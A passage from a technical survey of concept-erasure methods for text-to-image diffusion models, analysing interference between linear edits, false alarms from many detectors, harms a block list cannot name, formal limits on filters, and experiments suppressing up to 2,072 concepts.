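Linear algebra describes fairly precisely what happens when many concepts share the same matrices, and this affects weight edits like UCE at least as much as SafeCtrl. Long lists of concepts may also cause problems because detectors' occasional mistakes add up, some harms don't match any concept a list could name, and a check that uses little compute may not recognise everything a powerful model can produce. Each of these arguments rests on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

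### Interference between linear edits

Suppose each word's embedding has only two numbers. "Pikachu" is (1, 0), "mouse" is (0.8, 0.6) and "hamster" is (0.6, 0.8). A developer wants a matrix $W$ that sends "Pikachu" to zero and leaves "mouse" unchanged, but doesn't consider "hamster".

These two demands leave no choice about $W$. Its first column must be zero, because $W$ sends (1, 0) to zero. The output for "mouse" is then 0.6 times the second column, and since this has to equal (0.8, 0.6), the second column is about (1.33, 1):

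$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}0&1.33\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.07\\0.80\end{pmatrix}$$

In this toy model, "hamster" becomes a third longer and points in exactly the same direction as "mouse", so a request for a hamster produces an exaggerated mouse. A word at (0, 1), which has nothing in common with "Pikachu", moves even further, to (1.33, 1). Simply subtracting the Pikachu direction would have left that word unchanged but cut "mouse" down to (0, 0.6). Protecting a close neighbour exactly therefore distorts other words, and the distortion grows as the neighbour gets closer to the target. With "mouse" at about (0.98, 0.2), the unrelated word would move to (4.9, 1).

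If the developer now adds "hamster" to the retained concepts, there are three requirements, and an edit can meet at most two exactly. UCE's least-squares edit, with equal weights and no stability term, spreads the error across all three and meets none exactly. It leaves "Pikachu" at (0.07, 0) and moves "mouse" to (0.59, 0.60) and "hamster" to (0.76, 0.80).

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a general version of this for a single target $c$. Let $p$ be a retained concept, and let $N$ be the sum of $vv^{\top}$ over the target and all the retained concepts. Then

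$$\lVert\Delta W\,p\rVert\ \ge\ \lambda\,\lVert\Delta W\,c\rVert,\qquad \lambda=\frac{c^{\top}N^{-1}p}{c^{\top}N^{-1}c}$$

whenever $\lambda$ is positive. For "mouse" in the three-word example, $\lambda$ is 0.22, so the edit moves "mouse" at least 22% as far as it moves "Pikachu".

Real text embeddings have 768 dimensions or more, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. In 768 dimensions, a matrix's outputs for 768 linearly independent embeddings determine its output for every other embedding, because each of the others is a weighted sum of those 768. One matrix can therefore meet thousands of exact constraints only if they are consistent with each other, and constraints that delete some concepts while leaving similar ones unchanged generally aren't.

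Interference comes entirely from overlap between concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives a formula for deleting several concepts from an embedding $e$ at once:

$$r=e-C\,G^{+}P_S\,C^{\top}e,\qquad G=C^{\top}C$$

The columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, $P_S$ selects the ones to delete, and $G$ records how much each pair overlaps ($G^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse). The formula sets the scores of the selected concepts to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If all the vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, $G$ is the identity matrix and the formula becomes plain subtraction.

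In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. A few dozen unrelated concepts should therefore hardly affect each other, but the small overlaps add up as the list grows. If a developer computed 1,000 edits separately and added them together, an unrelated word would move about as far as a target does, assuming random directions and edits of similar size. Real block lists are probably worse than random because they contain groups of similar concepts, such as actors or cartoon characters.

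However, the dimension count only rules out exact solutions. An approximate solution is good enough if the prompt "hamster" still produces pictures of hamsters. The argument predicts that errors will grow as more concepts are suppressed, but not how many concepts it would take for users to notice.

### Null-space edits and the room they need

A developer can avoid some of this by allowing only weight changes that have no effect on the retained concepts. If $C_0$ is a matrix whose columns are the retained embeddings, the change must satisfy $\Delta W\,C_0=0$. This guarantees identical outputs for every listed embedding and every weighted sum of them. These edits act only in the null space of the retained concepts, meaning the directions at right angles to all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this method in *SPEED*, as do Zhang, Cheng and colleagues.

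The two-word edit above is already a null-space edit, since its change sends "mouse" to zero, yet it still distorts "hamster". The guarantee only covers what is on the list, so the obvious remedy is a longer list, which uses up the available room:

$$\text{free dimensions}=768-\mathrm{rank}(C_0)$$

With 700 independent retained concepts, 68 dimensions are left for all the targets together. With 768, none are left and no change is permitted. Problems start before the dimensions run out, because in Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' solution for one target, the size of the change is inversely proportional to the length of the part of the target outside the span of the retained concepts. That length is 0.6 in the toy example. At 0.05, the change would be twelve times as large and would do correspondingly more damage to any concept not listed.

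When the list of retained concepts is long, developers can treat directions that those concepts barely use as if they were free. This makes room for the targets but no longer guarantees that the retained concepts stay exactly the same. Li and colleagues write that a short list protects too little, while a long one makes the null space inaccurate. They therefore shorten the list selectively. They compute the edit that would suppress the targets without any protection, measure how far it would move each retained concept, and keep only the concepts it would move more than average. They then add slight variations of the remaining concepts. They also hold fixed the embeddings of the start-of-prompt marker and the empty prompt, which image generation always depends on.

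This response is sensible, because a concept that an edit barely affects doesn't need protection. Its weakness is that the threshold is relative. A long and varied block list could noticeably shift nearly every retained concept, and the filter would still drop those that shifted less than average.

In practice, even listed concepts degrade slightly. When one of ten objects was erased, recognition of the other nine fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' method, against 6.7 with UCE. They attribute the loss to the text encoder, which adds information about each word's position and mixes the words of a prompt together, so the model never receives exactly the vector that the edit protects. On FLUX, a newer image model, they edited the embedding layers directly, and the average loss was only 0.6 points.

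### Neurons that several concepts share

Controls that steer internal features run into overlap inside the network, where many neurons respond to more than one concept. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, argue that much collateral damage comes from this. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It deletes the sensitive features on a trial basis and measures how far each harmless feature $j$ shifts on average:

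$$\delta_j=\mathbb{E}\,\lvert z_j-z'_j\rvert$$

Here $z_j$ and $z'_j$ are the feature's activations before and after the deletion. The method then protects the harmless features with the largest shifts. If $d$ is the combined sensitive direction and $P$ projects onto the space of the protected features, the method subtracts a multiple of

$$d^{*}=(I-P)\,d$$

instead of $d$ itself. For nudity, this works very well on the paper's measures. Detections fell from 646 to 5, and the CLIP score on everyday scenes barely changed, from 31.34 to 31.33.

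Suppressing more concepts would presumably disturb more harmless features. Protecting those features would enlarge the protected space, leaving less of $d$ to subtract. If $d$ lay entirely inside that space, $d^{*}$ would be zero and the method would suppress nothing. The developer can cap the number of protected features, as Shi and colleagues do, but that leaves the rest unprotected.

Sparse autoencoders don't fully separate concepts either. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found neurons whose activations overlap considerably across concepts, both in the original model and in the autoencoders. It proposes strongly suppressing only the activation values that are distinctive of the target concept, and weakening shared values more cautiously. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) points out a separate problem with linear projection. If a model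 encodes a concept non-linearly, the projection might have to delete extra dimensions that also carry other information.

### Gates and routing

A change to the cross-attention matrices can harm retained concepts even if it leaves their typical embeddings alone. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, model the words of retained concepts as clusters of points. Cluster $r$ has centre $\mu_r$, variance $\sigma_r^2$ and share $\pi_r$ of the total. For a prompt $E$ about a retained concept, the expected squared change is

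$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W\,E\rVert^2=\Big(\sum_r\pi_r\sigma_r^2\Big)\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2+\sum_r\pi_r\lVert\Delta W\,\mu_r\rVert^2$$

A null-space edit can reduce the last term to zero by protecting the centres. The term before it depends only on how widely the words scatter and on the size of the edit, which must be large enough to move the targets.

This result is weaker than it looks because it feeds into an upper bound on the change in the attention output, so a large value allows for damage but doesn't guarantee it. It also assumes that words are spread equally in every direction. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) placed each concept in thousands of different sentences and found that the concept's embeddings occupy very few dimensions. An edit might be able to avoid those dimensions, so the formula probably overstates the unavoidable damage.

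A non-linear control can avoid the problem by acting on some prompts and not on others. Lee and colleagues show that the expected change to retained concepts would be zero if a gate multiplied the edit by one for targets and by zero for everything else. They consider such a gate infeasible. If Bill Clinton is a target and Bill Murray is not, the gate has to depend on the surrounding words, so that the edit applies to "Bill" in one prompt and not in the other. Their method, CPE, trains a small gate of this kind for each target.

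GLoCE, the method in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025), applies its gate to image features instead, so it can alter the region that contains the target while leaving a retained concept elsewhere in the same picture unchanged. Upman et al. (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, keep the weights unchanged and look for a better direction to subtract. Their approach is related to Fisher's linear discriminant, which accounts for the spread of the data when choosing the direction that best separates two groups.

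With gates, the difficulty becomes detecting the targets. When there are several targets, CPE applies to each word only the module whose gate has the highest value. Adding a target can raise that highest value but never lower it, so a harmless word becomes more likely to trigger a module as the list of targets grows. Seo and colleagues also object that earlier non-linear modules take longer to run with every concept added.

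Their system, ETC, divides the work among several small networks, called experts, and a router decides which of them handle each embedding. Targets that go to different experts don't have to share the same weights, and the limit of 768 demands doesn't apply, because the module as a whole isn't a single linear map. ETC also needs no list of concepts to retain. It estimates the distribution of each target's embeddings, trains the module to change typical ones, and uses unlikely ones from the edge of the distribution as examples to leave unchanged. This assumes that a module that leaves embeddings at the edge unchanged will do the same for those further away. How precisely a trained router separates thousands of neighbouring concepts is an empirical question.

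### False alarms add up

Suppose a company runs 1,000 detectors, one per concept, and each wrongly reacts to 0.1% of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless prompts that set off at least one detector is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

The chance that a harmless prompt raises a false alarm would be 9.5% with 100 detectors and 99.3% with 5,000. With a list of 1,000 concepts, if one prompt in a hundred asks for something on the list and the detectors catch every such request, fewer than 2% of the prompts that raise an alarm would be genuine cases.

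To keep the total at 1%, each of the 1,000 detectors could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 100,000. A developer can achieve that by raising the threshold, but the detectors then miss more targets. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for harmless prompts and targets, the threshold has to rise from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations above the average score for harmless prompts. A detector that previously missed 12% of its targets would then miss half of them.

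The result depends heavily on the assumption that detectors err independently. If all 1,000 detectors made their mistakes on the same prompts, only 0.1% of harmless prompts would be affected. If no two ever reacted to the same harmless prompt, every harmless prompt would set off exactly one. The average is one false alarm per harmless prompt in both cases. If the detectors formed 50 independent groups whose members always erred together, 4.9% of harmless prompts would be affected.

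In practice, errors by different detectors probably share causes. *DSS* (2026) studied the gates that control when a concept is suppressed and found that text embeddings respond strongly to sensitive words in a prompt, which can trigger a false alarm even when the finished image doesn't contain the concept. A phrase like "photo shoot" might therefore set off the detectors for guns, blood and injury together. Features from the middle of the image network matched the finished image better, so using them should reduce such errors. Errors could also overlap less often than chance would predict. A detector for one Dutch painter and a detector for one pop singer would rarely respond to the same harmless prompt, so adding new kinds of concept could push the total above the figure for independent errors.

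The obvious alternative is a single shared detector, because the developer can set its overall false alarm rate directly. SafeCtrl works roughly this way, using one risk map for all unsafe tokens. With a shared detector, the false alarm rate stays at 0.1% by design, but the detector needs a more complicated boundary as more concepts share it, so it may miss more targets instead.

How much a false alarm affects users depends on what the control does in response. A filter that refuses 63% of harmless prompts is useless, but false alarms would be less disruptive if the control altered only part of the picture. Weight edits have no detectors, so they produce no false alarms in this sense, but their small shifts accumulate.

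### Harms that a list cannot name

A block list also needs entries that describe the harm. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues define a target formally as a set of prompts together with a set of unwanted images. Suppression succeeds if, for every prompt in the set, the chance of an unwanted image is at most some small tolerance $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}\,[\,x\in\mathcal{X}_{target}\mid c\,]\le\delta\quad\text{for every }c\in\mathcal{C}_{target}$$

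This suits a named character such as Pikachu. Most people who know him can tell whether a picture shows him, and most of the relevant prompts contain his name. Some prompts describe him without naming him, and some images are borderline, such as a child in a yellow costume, but a developer can decide how to treat most of these cases in advance.

An open category such as violence has no such boundaries. It includes wars, boxing matches, slapstick and crucifixions, and no list of words covers them all. Developers therefore substitute something they can measure. Shi and colleagues use the Q16 classifier for violence, and for nudity they count detections in eight body-part classes. Three of these classes, feet, bellies and armpits, account for 342 of the 646 detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. More than half of the "nudity" in that baseline could come from people in swimwear or sandals.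 A method can score very well on such a measure without matching what anyone means by the category, and it may suppress harmless pictures.

The formal definition fails altogether for harms that depend on consent or context, because the same image can be harmful in one case and acceptable in another. A realistic picture of a politician being arrested could be satire on a comedy site or a hoax on the eve of an election. An actor's face in an advertisement is fine if the actor has licensed it and an abuse otherwise. No set of images therefore contains exactly the harmful cases. A block list can ban every picture of the politician or allow them all, and either choice will sometimes be wrong.

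Blocking combinations gives a developer finer control. A service might allow the politician and allow arrests, but not the two together. A linear edit can't do this if the model represents the combination as the sum of its parts, because

$$W(a+b)=Wa+Wb$$

A linear edit that leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged also leaves $a+b$ unchanged. Text encoders mix the words of a prompt, so a combination may have features of its own that an edit can target. If it doesn't, the control has to be non-linear, such as a gate that activates only when both parts are present, or a filter applied to the whole prompt.

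Combinations also make the list much longer. A thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody could review them individually, so a developer would need general rules, such as "no real person in a crime scene", and a detector for each part of a rule. A combination can also be spread across several requests. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in language models, individually permissible outputs can be combined into something the provider would have blocked.

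Even suppressing combinations of concepts can't account for consent, because consent appears in neither the prompt nor the picture. A service could record who holds a licence for an actor's likeness and lift the block for that customer. A decoupled control has a clear advantage over a weight edit for this purpose, because it can use information from outside the model and treat two users differently. Context after publication is harder to account for, because the service usually doesn't know where the picture will end up.

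### Formal limits on filtering

Even a well-defined target may be hard for a filter to recognise. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic rules, such as "contains no word from this list", from semantic ones, such as "gives no instructions for a crime". An algorithm can always check a syntactic rule. For semantic rules about what computer code does, however, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted.

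Rice's theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. They also add a theorem for outputs of limited length. It assumes a model that follows instructions reliably and a filter that has no information about what the recipient can read out of a text. Under these conditions, a consistent semantic rule must permit either every output or none. Real models make mistakes when following instructions, so the first assumption may not hold for a model on its own, but access to tools such as a code interpreter could make it realistic.

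Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters that use less compute than the model they guard. They regard this as the normal case because a filter as capable as the model could replace it, and would itself have to be made safe. Their main theorem is that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a fixed, long time to solve. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

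The theorem proves only that some models have this property, using one that Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose. It doesn't show that Stable Diffusion or any commercial chatbot has it, or estimate how often a filter would fail with ordinary users. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Two further theorems also cover more powerful filters and need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they assume a model that actively helps the malicious user.

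An output filter has more information than a prompt filter, and the theoretical limits on it depend on how harm is defined. Ball and colleagues prove that harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from safe ones even for a filter that runs longer than the model, but their proof constructs the definition of harm along with the model. They also note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain groups of customers. By contrast, recognising Pikachu in a picture takes far less work than drawing him, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt output filters for named characters and similar targets.

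Rewriting a prompt instead of rejecting it doesn't necessarily help. Ball and colleagues extend their result to filters that can reword prompts within certain limits, provided that a watermark (a hidden statistical signal in text) could survive the same changes. The theorem doesn't cover filters with more freedom to rewrite, but they would also be more likely to change what an honest user asked for.

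These theorems already apply when only one kind of output is forbidden, so they don't depend on the length of the block list. Ball and colleagues conclude from their results that safety can't come from filters outside a model's architecture and weights. That conclusion covers a safety checker that sees only prompts and finished images, but not SafeCtrl, which is decoupled from the model but reads its internal features at each step. The theorems don't settle whether that access is enough.

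## Experiments that increase the number of suppressed concepts

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that most methods could handle fewer than five concepts at once. In April 2026, Seo and colleagues reported suppressing 2,072 in a single model. The two figures are hard to compare directly because researchers changed the kinds of concept and the ways of measuring success between the two papers. Suppressing many concepts is also only useful if the model can still draw everything else.

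### A hundred celebrities

MACE trains an adapter for each target concept and merges them all into the model's weights. It also deals with a problem that simpler edits don't address: the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. In "Pikachu holding a banana on a beach", the embedding of "beach" carries a trace of Pikachu, which can be enough for the model to draw Pikachu. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

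MACE therefore starts by editing the cross-attention matrices so that the surrounding words produce the same keys and values they would next to a generic word. It then trains the adapters. For each target, the original model generates eight images, a segmentation tool outlines the target in them, and 50 training steps reduce the influence of the target's name on the outlined patches. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps because the early ones determine only that the image will contain a face, so changing them to block Paul Walker could affect images of anyone else named Paul.

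Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom a public face detector recognised in more than 99% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of them. They retained 100 and suppressed 1, 5, 10 or all 100 of the others. When they suppressed all 100, the detector still recognised the celebrity in 4.3% of the pictures of suppressed celebrities and 84.6% of the pictures of retained ones.

The results depended heavily on how the adapters were merged. When Lu and colleagues averaged the 100 adapters, recognition of the targets fell to 0.08%, but recognition of the retained celebrities also fell, to 32.2%. Merging the same adapters with a closed-form calculation raised recognition of the retained celebrities to 61.8%, but raised recognition of the targets to 18.7%. Concentrating the training on the later steps produced the final result. Interference between targets was therefore already a serious problem at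 100, and careful engineering removed much of it. Some remained, since MACE's overall score fell noticeably between 10 targets and 100. Lu and colleagues warn that this could limit attempts to suppress thousands of concepts.

SPEED, a later null-space edit by Li and colleagues, suppresses 100 celebrities in five seconds, which they report is 350 times faster than competing methods. This speed lets a developer who receives a new request recompute the edit for the whole list from the original weights, instead of adding another edit to a model that already has many.

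It is less clear whether SPEED also protects retained concepts better. Li and colleagues report that it consistently does. But when Seo and colleagues suppressed 50 celebrities, the detector recognised 73.8% of the retained celebrities after SPEED, 84.6% after MACE and 90.9% with the unmodified model. The result may depend on which concepts the developer lists for protection.

### Fifty kinds of object

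Deng and colleagues tested their method, ScaPre, on 50 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A word like "church" covers many different buildings, whereas a celebrity's name refers to one person. ScaPre is the closed-form edit that takes 120 seconds for 50 concepts.

ScaPre adds several safeguards to the usual calculation. It restrains the edit along directions where many targets overlap, because conflicts are most likely there. It also pulls the edited matrix part of the way back towards the original, so that the correlations between its outputs stay similar. A third safeguard identifies the output channels of the matrix that have most to do with the targets. For each channel $i$, ScaPre computes the mutual information

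$$\mathrm{MI}_i=\sum_{z,y}p_i(z,y)\log\frac{p_i(y\mid z)}{p_i(y)}$$

where $z$ records whether the channel is active and $y$ whether the input contains a target. The fraction compares how likely a value of $y$ is once $z$ is known with how likely it is overall. If a channel is active equally often with and without a target, the sum is zero, and the edit should mostly leave that channel alone.

Deng and colleagues suppressed 10 objects together, then 50. The table shows how often an image classifier still recognised the targets, and the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) on everyday scenes. ESD is an older method that retrains the U-Net to steer away from a target, rather like a permanent negative prompt.

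| Method | Targets recognised, 10 objects | CLIP score, 10 objects | Targets recognised, 50 objects | CLIP score, 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 31.43 | 87.7% | 31.43 |
| ScaPre | 0.8% | 30.43 | 3.9% | 29.41 |
| ESD | 38.7% | 30.14 | 19.6% | 28.21 |
| UCE | 8.5% | 29.45 | 0.0% | 22.23 |
| MACE | 78.5% | 31.02 | 78.9% | 31.23 |

ScaPre did best overall, though the longer list weakened both its suppression and its image quality. UCE blocked all 50 targets, but its CLIP score suggests that the model no longer followed ordinary prompts.

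Surprisingly, MACE barely affected 50 objects, although it had made 100 celebrities almost unrecognisable. In Lu and colleagues' tests with objects, MACE reduced recognition to 8.5% on average, but they suppressed each object in a separate copy of the model. Perhaps suppressing several objects together is much harder than suppressing several people, or perhaps Deng and colleagues used settings that don't suit objects. In either case, the number of celebrities a method can suppress is weak evidence of how many objects it can suppress.

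Deng and colleagues claim that ScaPre can suppress up to five times as many concepts as the best competing method within acceptable image quality. That multiple depends on where they draw the line for "acceptable". The score they use to combine suppression and quality can't settle it either:

$$\mathrm{UQ}=100\cdot\frac{2\tilde{A}\tilde{C}}{\tilde{A}+\tilde{C}}$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ measures a method's suppression and $\tilde{C}$ its CLIP score, both relative to the average of all the methods compared. A method's UQ can therefore rise because the other methods got worse. ScaPre's UQ rose from 64.09 with ten objects to 65.30 with 50, although both underlying measurements in the table got worse.

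Artists' styles were easier to suppress. With 50 styles suppressed, ScaPre's FID on everyday scenes was 14.37, close to the original model's 13.60, while UCE's was 43.72.

### How ETC suppresses two thousand names

Seo and colleagues' list of targets has 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters. Their system, ETC, places a trained module between the text encoder and the image network. The module changes the embeddings of targets and is meant to leave other embeddings unchanged.

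The first step is to find out what a target's embeddings look like. A name has a slightly different embedding in every sentence, so Seo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 2,582 sentences with a gap, such as one about somebody lighting a small fire in the snow. They put each name into all of them and recorded the embedding of the name's last token. After compressing each embedding to 32 numbers, they described the resulting cloud of points as a mixture of four Student's t-distributions:

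$$P_c(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\pi_{c,i}\;t(z\mid\mu_{c,i},\Sigma_{c,i},\nu)$$

Each component has a centre $\mu_{c,i}$, a spread $\Sigma_{c,i}$ and a share $\pi_{c,i}$ of the points. The parameter $\nu$, which Seo and colleagues set to 2, makes values far from the centre much more likely than under a normal distribution. This matters because the module has to identify where a concept ends. They generated pictures from embeddings near the edge of the distribution for "Emma Watson". With normal distributions she was still plainly visible there, but with t-distributions the resemblance faded as the probability fell. When they suppressed 50 celebrities using normal distributions, 9.0% of the targets remained recognisable, compared with 0.24% using t-distributions.

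The second step is to choose what the model should draw instead. For each target, ETC picks three other concepts that are fairly similar to the target and close to one another, and merges their distributions. Then it looks for a map from the target's distribution to the merged one:

$$T(z)=A\,V z+b$$

$V$ converts between the two sets of compressed coordinates, and ETC chooses $A$ and $b$ to match the distributions as closely as possible. A more flexible map would fit better but give a worse result. In Seo and colleagues' example, such a map turns Chris Evans into a recognisable Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio or Chris Hemsworth. The simple map can only stretch, rotate and shift the whole distribution, so Evans becomes a face between the three that doesn't clearly belong to any of them. One substitute did as well as three on the detector's scores, so the reason for blending three is to keep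 the face anonymous, not to improve accuracy.

In the third step, Seo and colleagues train the module $M$ on both kinds of example:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert W(M(f_t)+f_t)-Wf_m\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert W(M(f_a)+f_a)-Wf_a\rVert^2$$

The layer $W$ passes text embeddings to the image network. The first term is small when a typical target embedding $f_t$ has the same effect as its substitute $f_m$. The second is small when the module leaves an embedding $f_a$ from the edge of the distribution unchanged. An embedding is typical if it lies inside the region that contains 90% of the probability. Extending the region to 99.9% suppressed the targets slightly better but cut recognition of retained celebrities from 89.4% to 82.5%.

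The module is a mixture of eight experts, and its router activates six of them for each embedding. Any two embeddings therefore share at least four experts, which limits how well the router can separate targets. In a test with 50 celebrities, the mixture let through 0.24% of the targets, compared with 0.48% for a single non-linear network with a similar number of parameters and 7.9% for a linear module of similar size. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the module being non-linear, at least with a list of 50.

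### What 203 people saw

No detector reliably recognises artistic styles or cartoon characters, so Seo and colleagues used human judges. Each of 203 participants saw 40 pairs of pictures, for a total of 8,120 responses. One picture in each pair came from the original model and the other from the same model with one of six controls. Participants judged whether the picture from the controlled model still showed the named concept and whether it was still of good quality. They didn't know which control had been used or whether it was supposed to block the concept.

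Seo and colleagues combine two shares into one score. $R_t$ is the share of pictures in which people still recognised a target, and $R_r$ is the same for retained concepts:

$$H=\frac{2}{(1-R_t)^{-1}+(R_r)^{-1}}$$

This is the harmonic mean of successful suppression and successful retention, so a control must do both to score well. If a control affects targets and retained concepts equally, $R_t$ and $R_r$ are equal and the score reduces to $2R(1-R)$, which is at most 0.5, the score of a control that ruins half of all pictures at random.

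Each cell below gives the share of targets still recognised, the share of retained concepts still recognised, and the score, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with all 2,072 targets suppressed.

| Control | Celebrities | Styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETC | 9.9% / 68.8% (0.78) | 13.0% / 71.9% (0.79) | 13.0% / 71.9% (0.79) |
| CPE | 16.4% / 54.4% (0.66) | 22.4% / 60.0% (0.68) | 11.5% / 43.0% (0.58) |
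| MACE | 39.6% / 46.8% (0.53) | 31.0% / 31.7% (0.43) | 16.2% / 16.2% (0.27) |
| UCE | 20.0% / 27.8% (0.41) | 25.4% / 24.0% (0.36) | 20.7% / 14.0% (0.24) |
| SPEED | 21.6% / 21.7% (0.34) | 14.3% / 19.4% (0.32) | 9.8% / 12.7% (0.22) |
| SAFREE | 87.9% / 90.1% (0.21) | 83.1% / 86.6% (0.28) | 84.6% / 84.3% (0.26) |

After SPEED's edit, people recognised retained celebrities no more often than blocked ones, so the edit had damaged both about equally. MACE did the same to characters, and UCE nearly did. All three make linear changes to the cross-attention weights, and one would expect failures like these with 2,072 targets because the number of embedding dimensions is limited. Only ETC and CPE scored above 0.5 on all three kinds of concept, and both use non-linear modules that respond differently to different prompts.

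SAFREE, which filters prompts and steers features without training, hardly suppressed anything. The length of the list is probably not the reason, because even with only 50 celebrities the detector recognised 86.7% of SAFREE's targets, compared with 91.4% with no content control.

ETC's own results are good, but it causes considerable collateral damage. The study has no retention figure for the unmodified model, but SAFREE changes so little that its retention of 84% to 90% roughly indicates the maximum. ETC's 69% to 72% is well below that. Seo and colleagues write that ETC matches or exceeds SAFREE on retained concepts, but their table shows otherwise. Image quality held up better, with participants judging it acceptable in 81% to 94% of cases.

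The study is large for this field but has too few responses to cover every concept on the list. If the 8,120 responses were spread evenly over six controls, each control received about 1,350, for 2,072 targets and 1,034 retained concepts. Participants therefore never judged ETC on more than half the concepts. The averages are reasonably precise, with a margin of error of roughly four to six percentage points per cell, but the study could easily have missed a group of names that ETC failed to block. ETC's figures for styles and characters are also identical to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

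Seo and colleagues also configured the competing methods. They tuned UCE and MACE for this test, and ran CPE with the settings its designers recommend for styles, which suppress more strongly than the settings they recommend for celebrities. The stronger suppression could explain some of CPE's damage to retained celebrities. The teams behind ETC and CPE overlap, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

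A second study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer model, with 515 targets and 6,120 responses from 153 people. With ETC, participants still recognised 23.1% of the blocked celebrities, 28.1% of the styles and 11.7% of the characters, compared with 72.9%, 74.0% and 69.3% of the retained ones. The scores for celebrities and characters are 0.75 and 0.78. Seo and colleagues report 0.62 for styles, but their formula gives 0.73. So ETC let through about twice the share of blocked celebrities and styles as on the older model, although the list was only a quarter as long. SPEED did much worse, and fewer than one in five of its pictures of targets were still of good quality.

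### Low counts from broken pictures

A control can reduce the number of unwanted pictures to zero by ruining the model. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed this in *HyperErase* with just 14 concepts: nudity, three painters and ten kinds of object. They applied ESD and their own system, HyperErase, to nudity alone, to all 14 concepts together, and to the 14 one after another. The table shows the number of exposed body parts that the NudeNet detector found in pictures from the I2P prompts, and two measures of quality on everyday scenes.

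| Treatment | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 621 | 17.84 | 31.08 |
| ESD, nudity only | 357 | 17.06 | 30.54 |
| ESD, 14 concepts together | 204 | 22.56 | 29.12 |
| ESD, one after another, nudity first | 0 | 198.93 | 17.28 |
| ESD, one after another, nudity last | 1 | 170.79 | 18.60 |
| HyperErase, 14 concepts together | 359 | 16.96 | 30.57 |
| HyperErase, one after another, nudity first | 666 | 17.64 | 30.96 |
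| HyperErase, one after another, nudity last | 332 | 17.03 | 30.57 |

Applying ESD to one concept after another gave an FID of 171 to 199, which means that the model no longer produced usable pictures of anything. The nudity count does not measure this damage, so on that count alone the control looks perfect. Suppressing the 14 concepts together did less harm, but the drop from 357 detections to 204 is still misleading, because image quality fell and the block on objects became weaker. The classifier recognised 18.1% of the blocked objects, up from 3.6% when ESD suppressed each object separately.

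Lu and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this with celebrities. After ESD had suppressed many of them, fewer of the model's pictures contained a face. A face detector would count the pictures without faces as successes. A count of suppressed concepts therefore means little without a check like the quality question in Seo and colleagues' study.

HyperErase uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, instead of a single permanent edit. Sun and colleagues first apply ESD to each concept separately and save 50 versions of the resulting adapter. They then train the hypernetwork to produce a suitable adapter from the text of a prompt. A prompt about a golf ball should get an adapter that blocks golf balls, and a prompt about none of the 14 concepts should get one that does almost nothing.

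With this approach, a longer list made little difference over the range Sun and colleagues tested. Nudity detections rose only from 348 with three concepts to 359 with 14, and image quality stayed the same. However, HyperErase imitates ESD, which itself removes fewer than half of the nudity detections. They also tried having HyperErase imitate a stronger method, RECE, which leaves 68 detections. HyperErase left 73 in its best run, but 301 in some runs.

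Adding concepts later is a bigger problem. When Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on nudity first and then on the other 13 concepts in turn, detections rose to 666, slightly more than with no control. Blocked objects also came back, with 69% recognisable when they were first in the sequence. Sun and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier training when they learn something new. They took no steps to prevent it, but still describe the system as suitable for continual learning because image quality stayed high.

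These tests are closer than the others to how a real list would grow, because requests from artists and actors arrive over time. In the experiments with 50, 100 or 2,072 targets, the researchers knew the whole list in advance. A company can avoid the problem by starting again from the original model for each update. This takes seconds with SPEED, but HyperErase requires retraining the hypernetwork on the full list.

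### Damage to similar concepts

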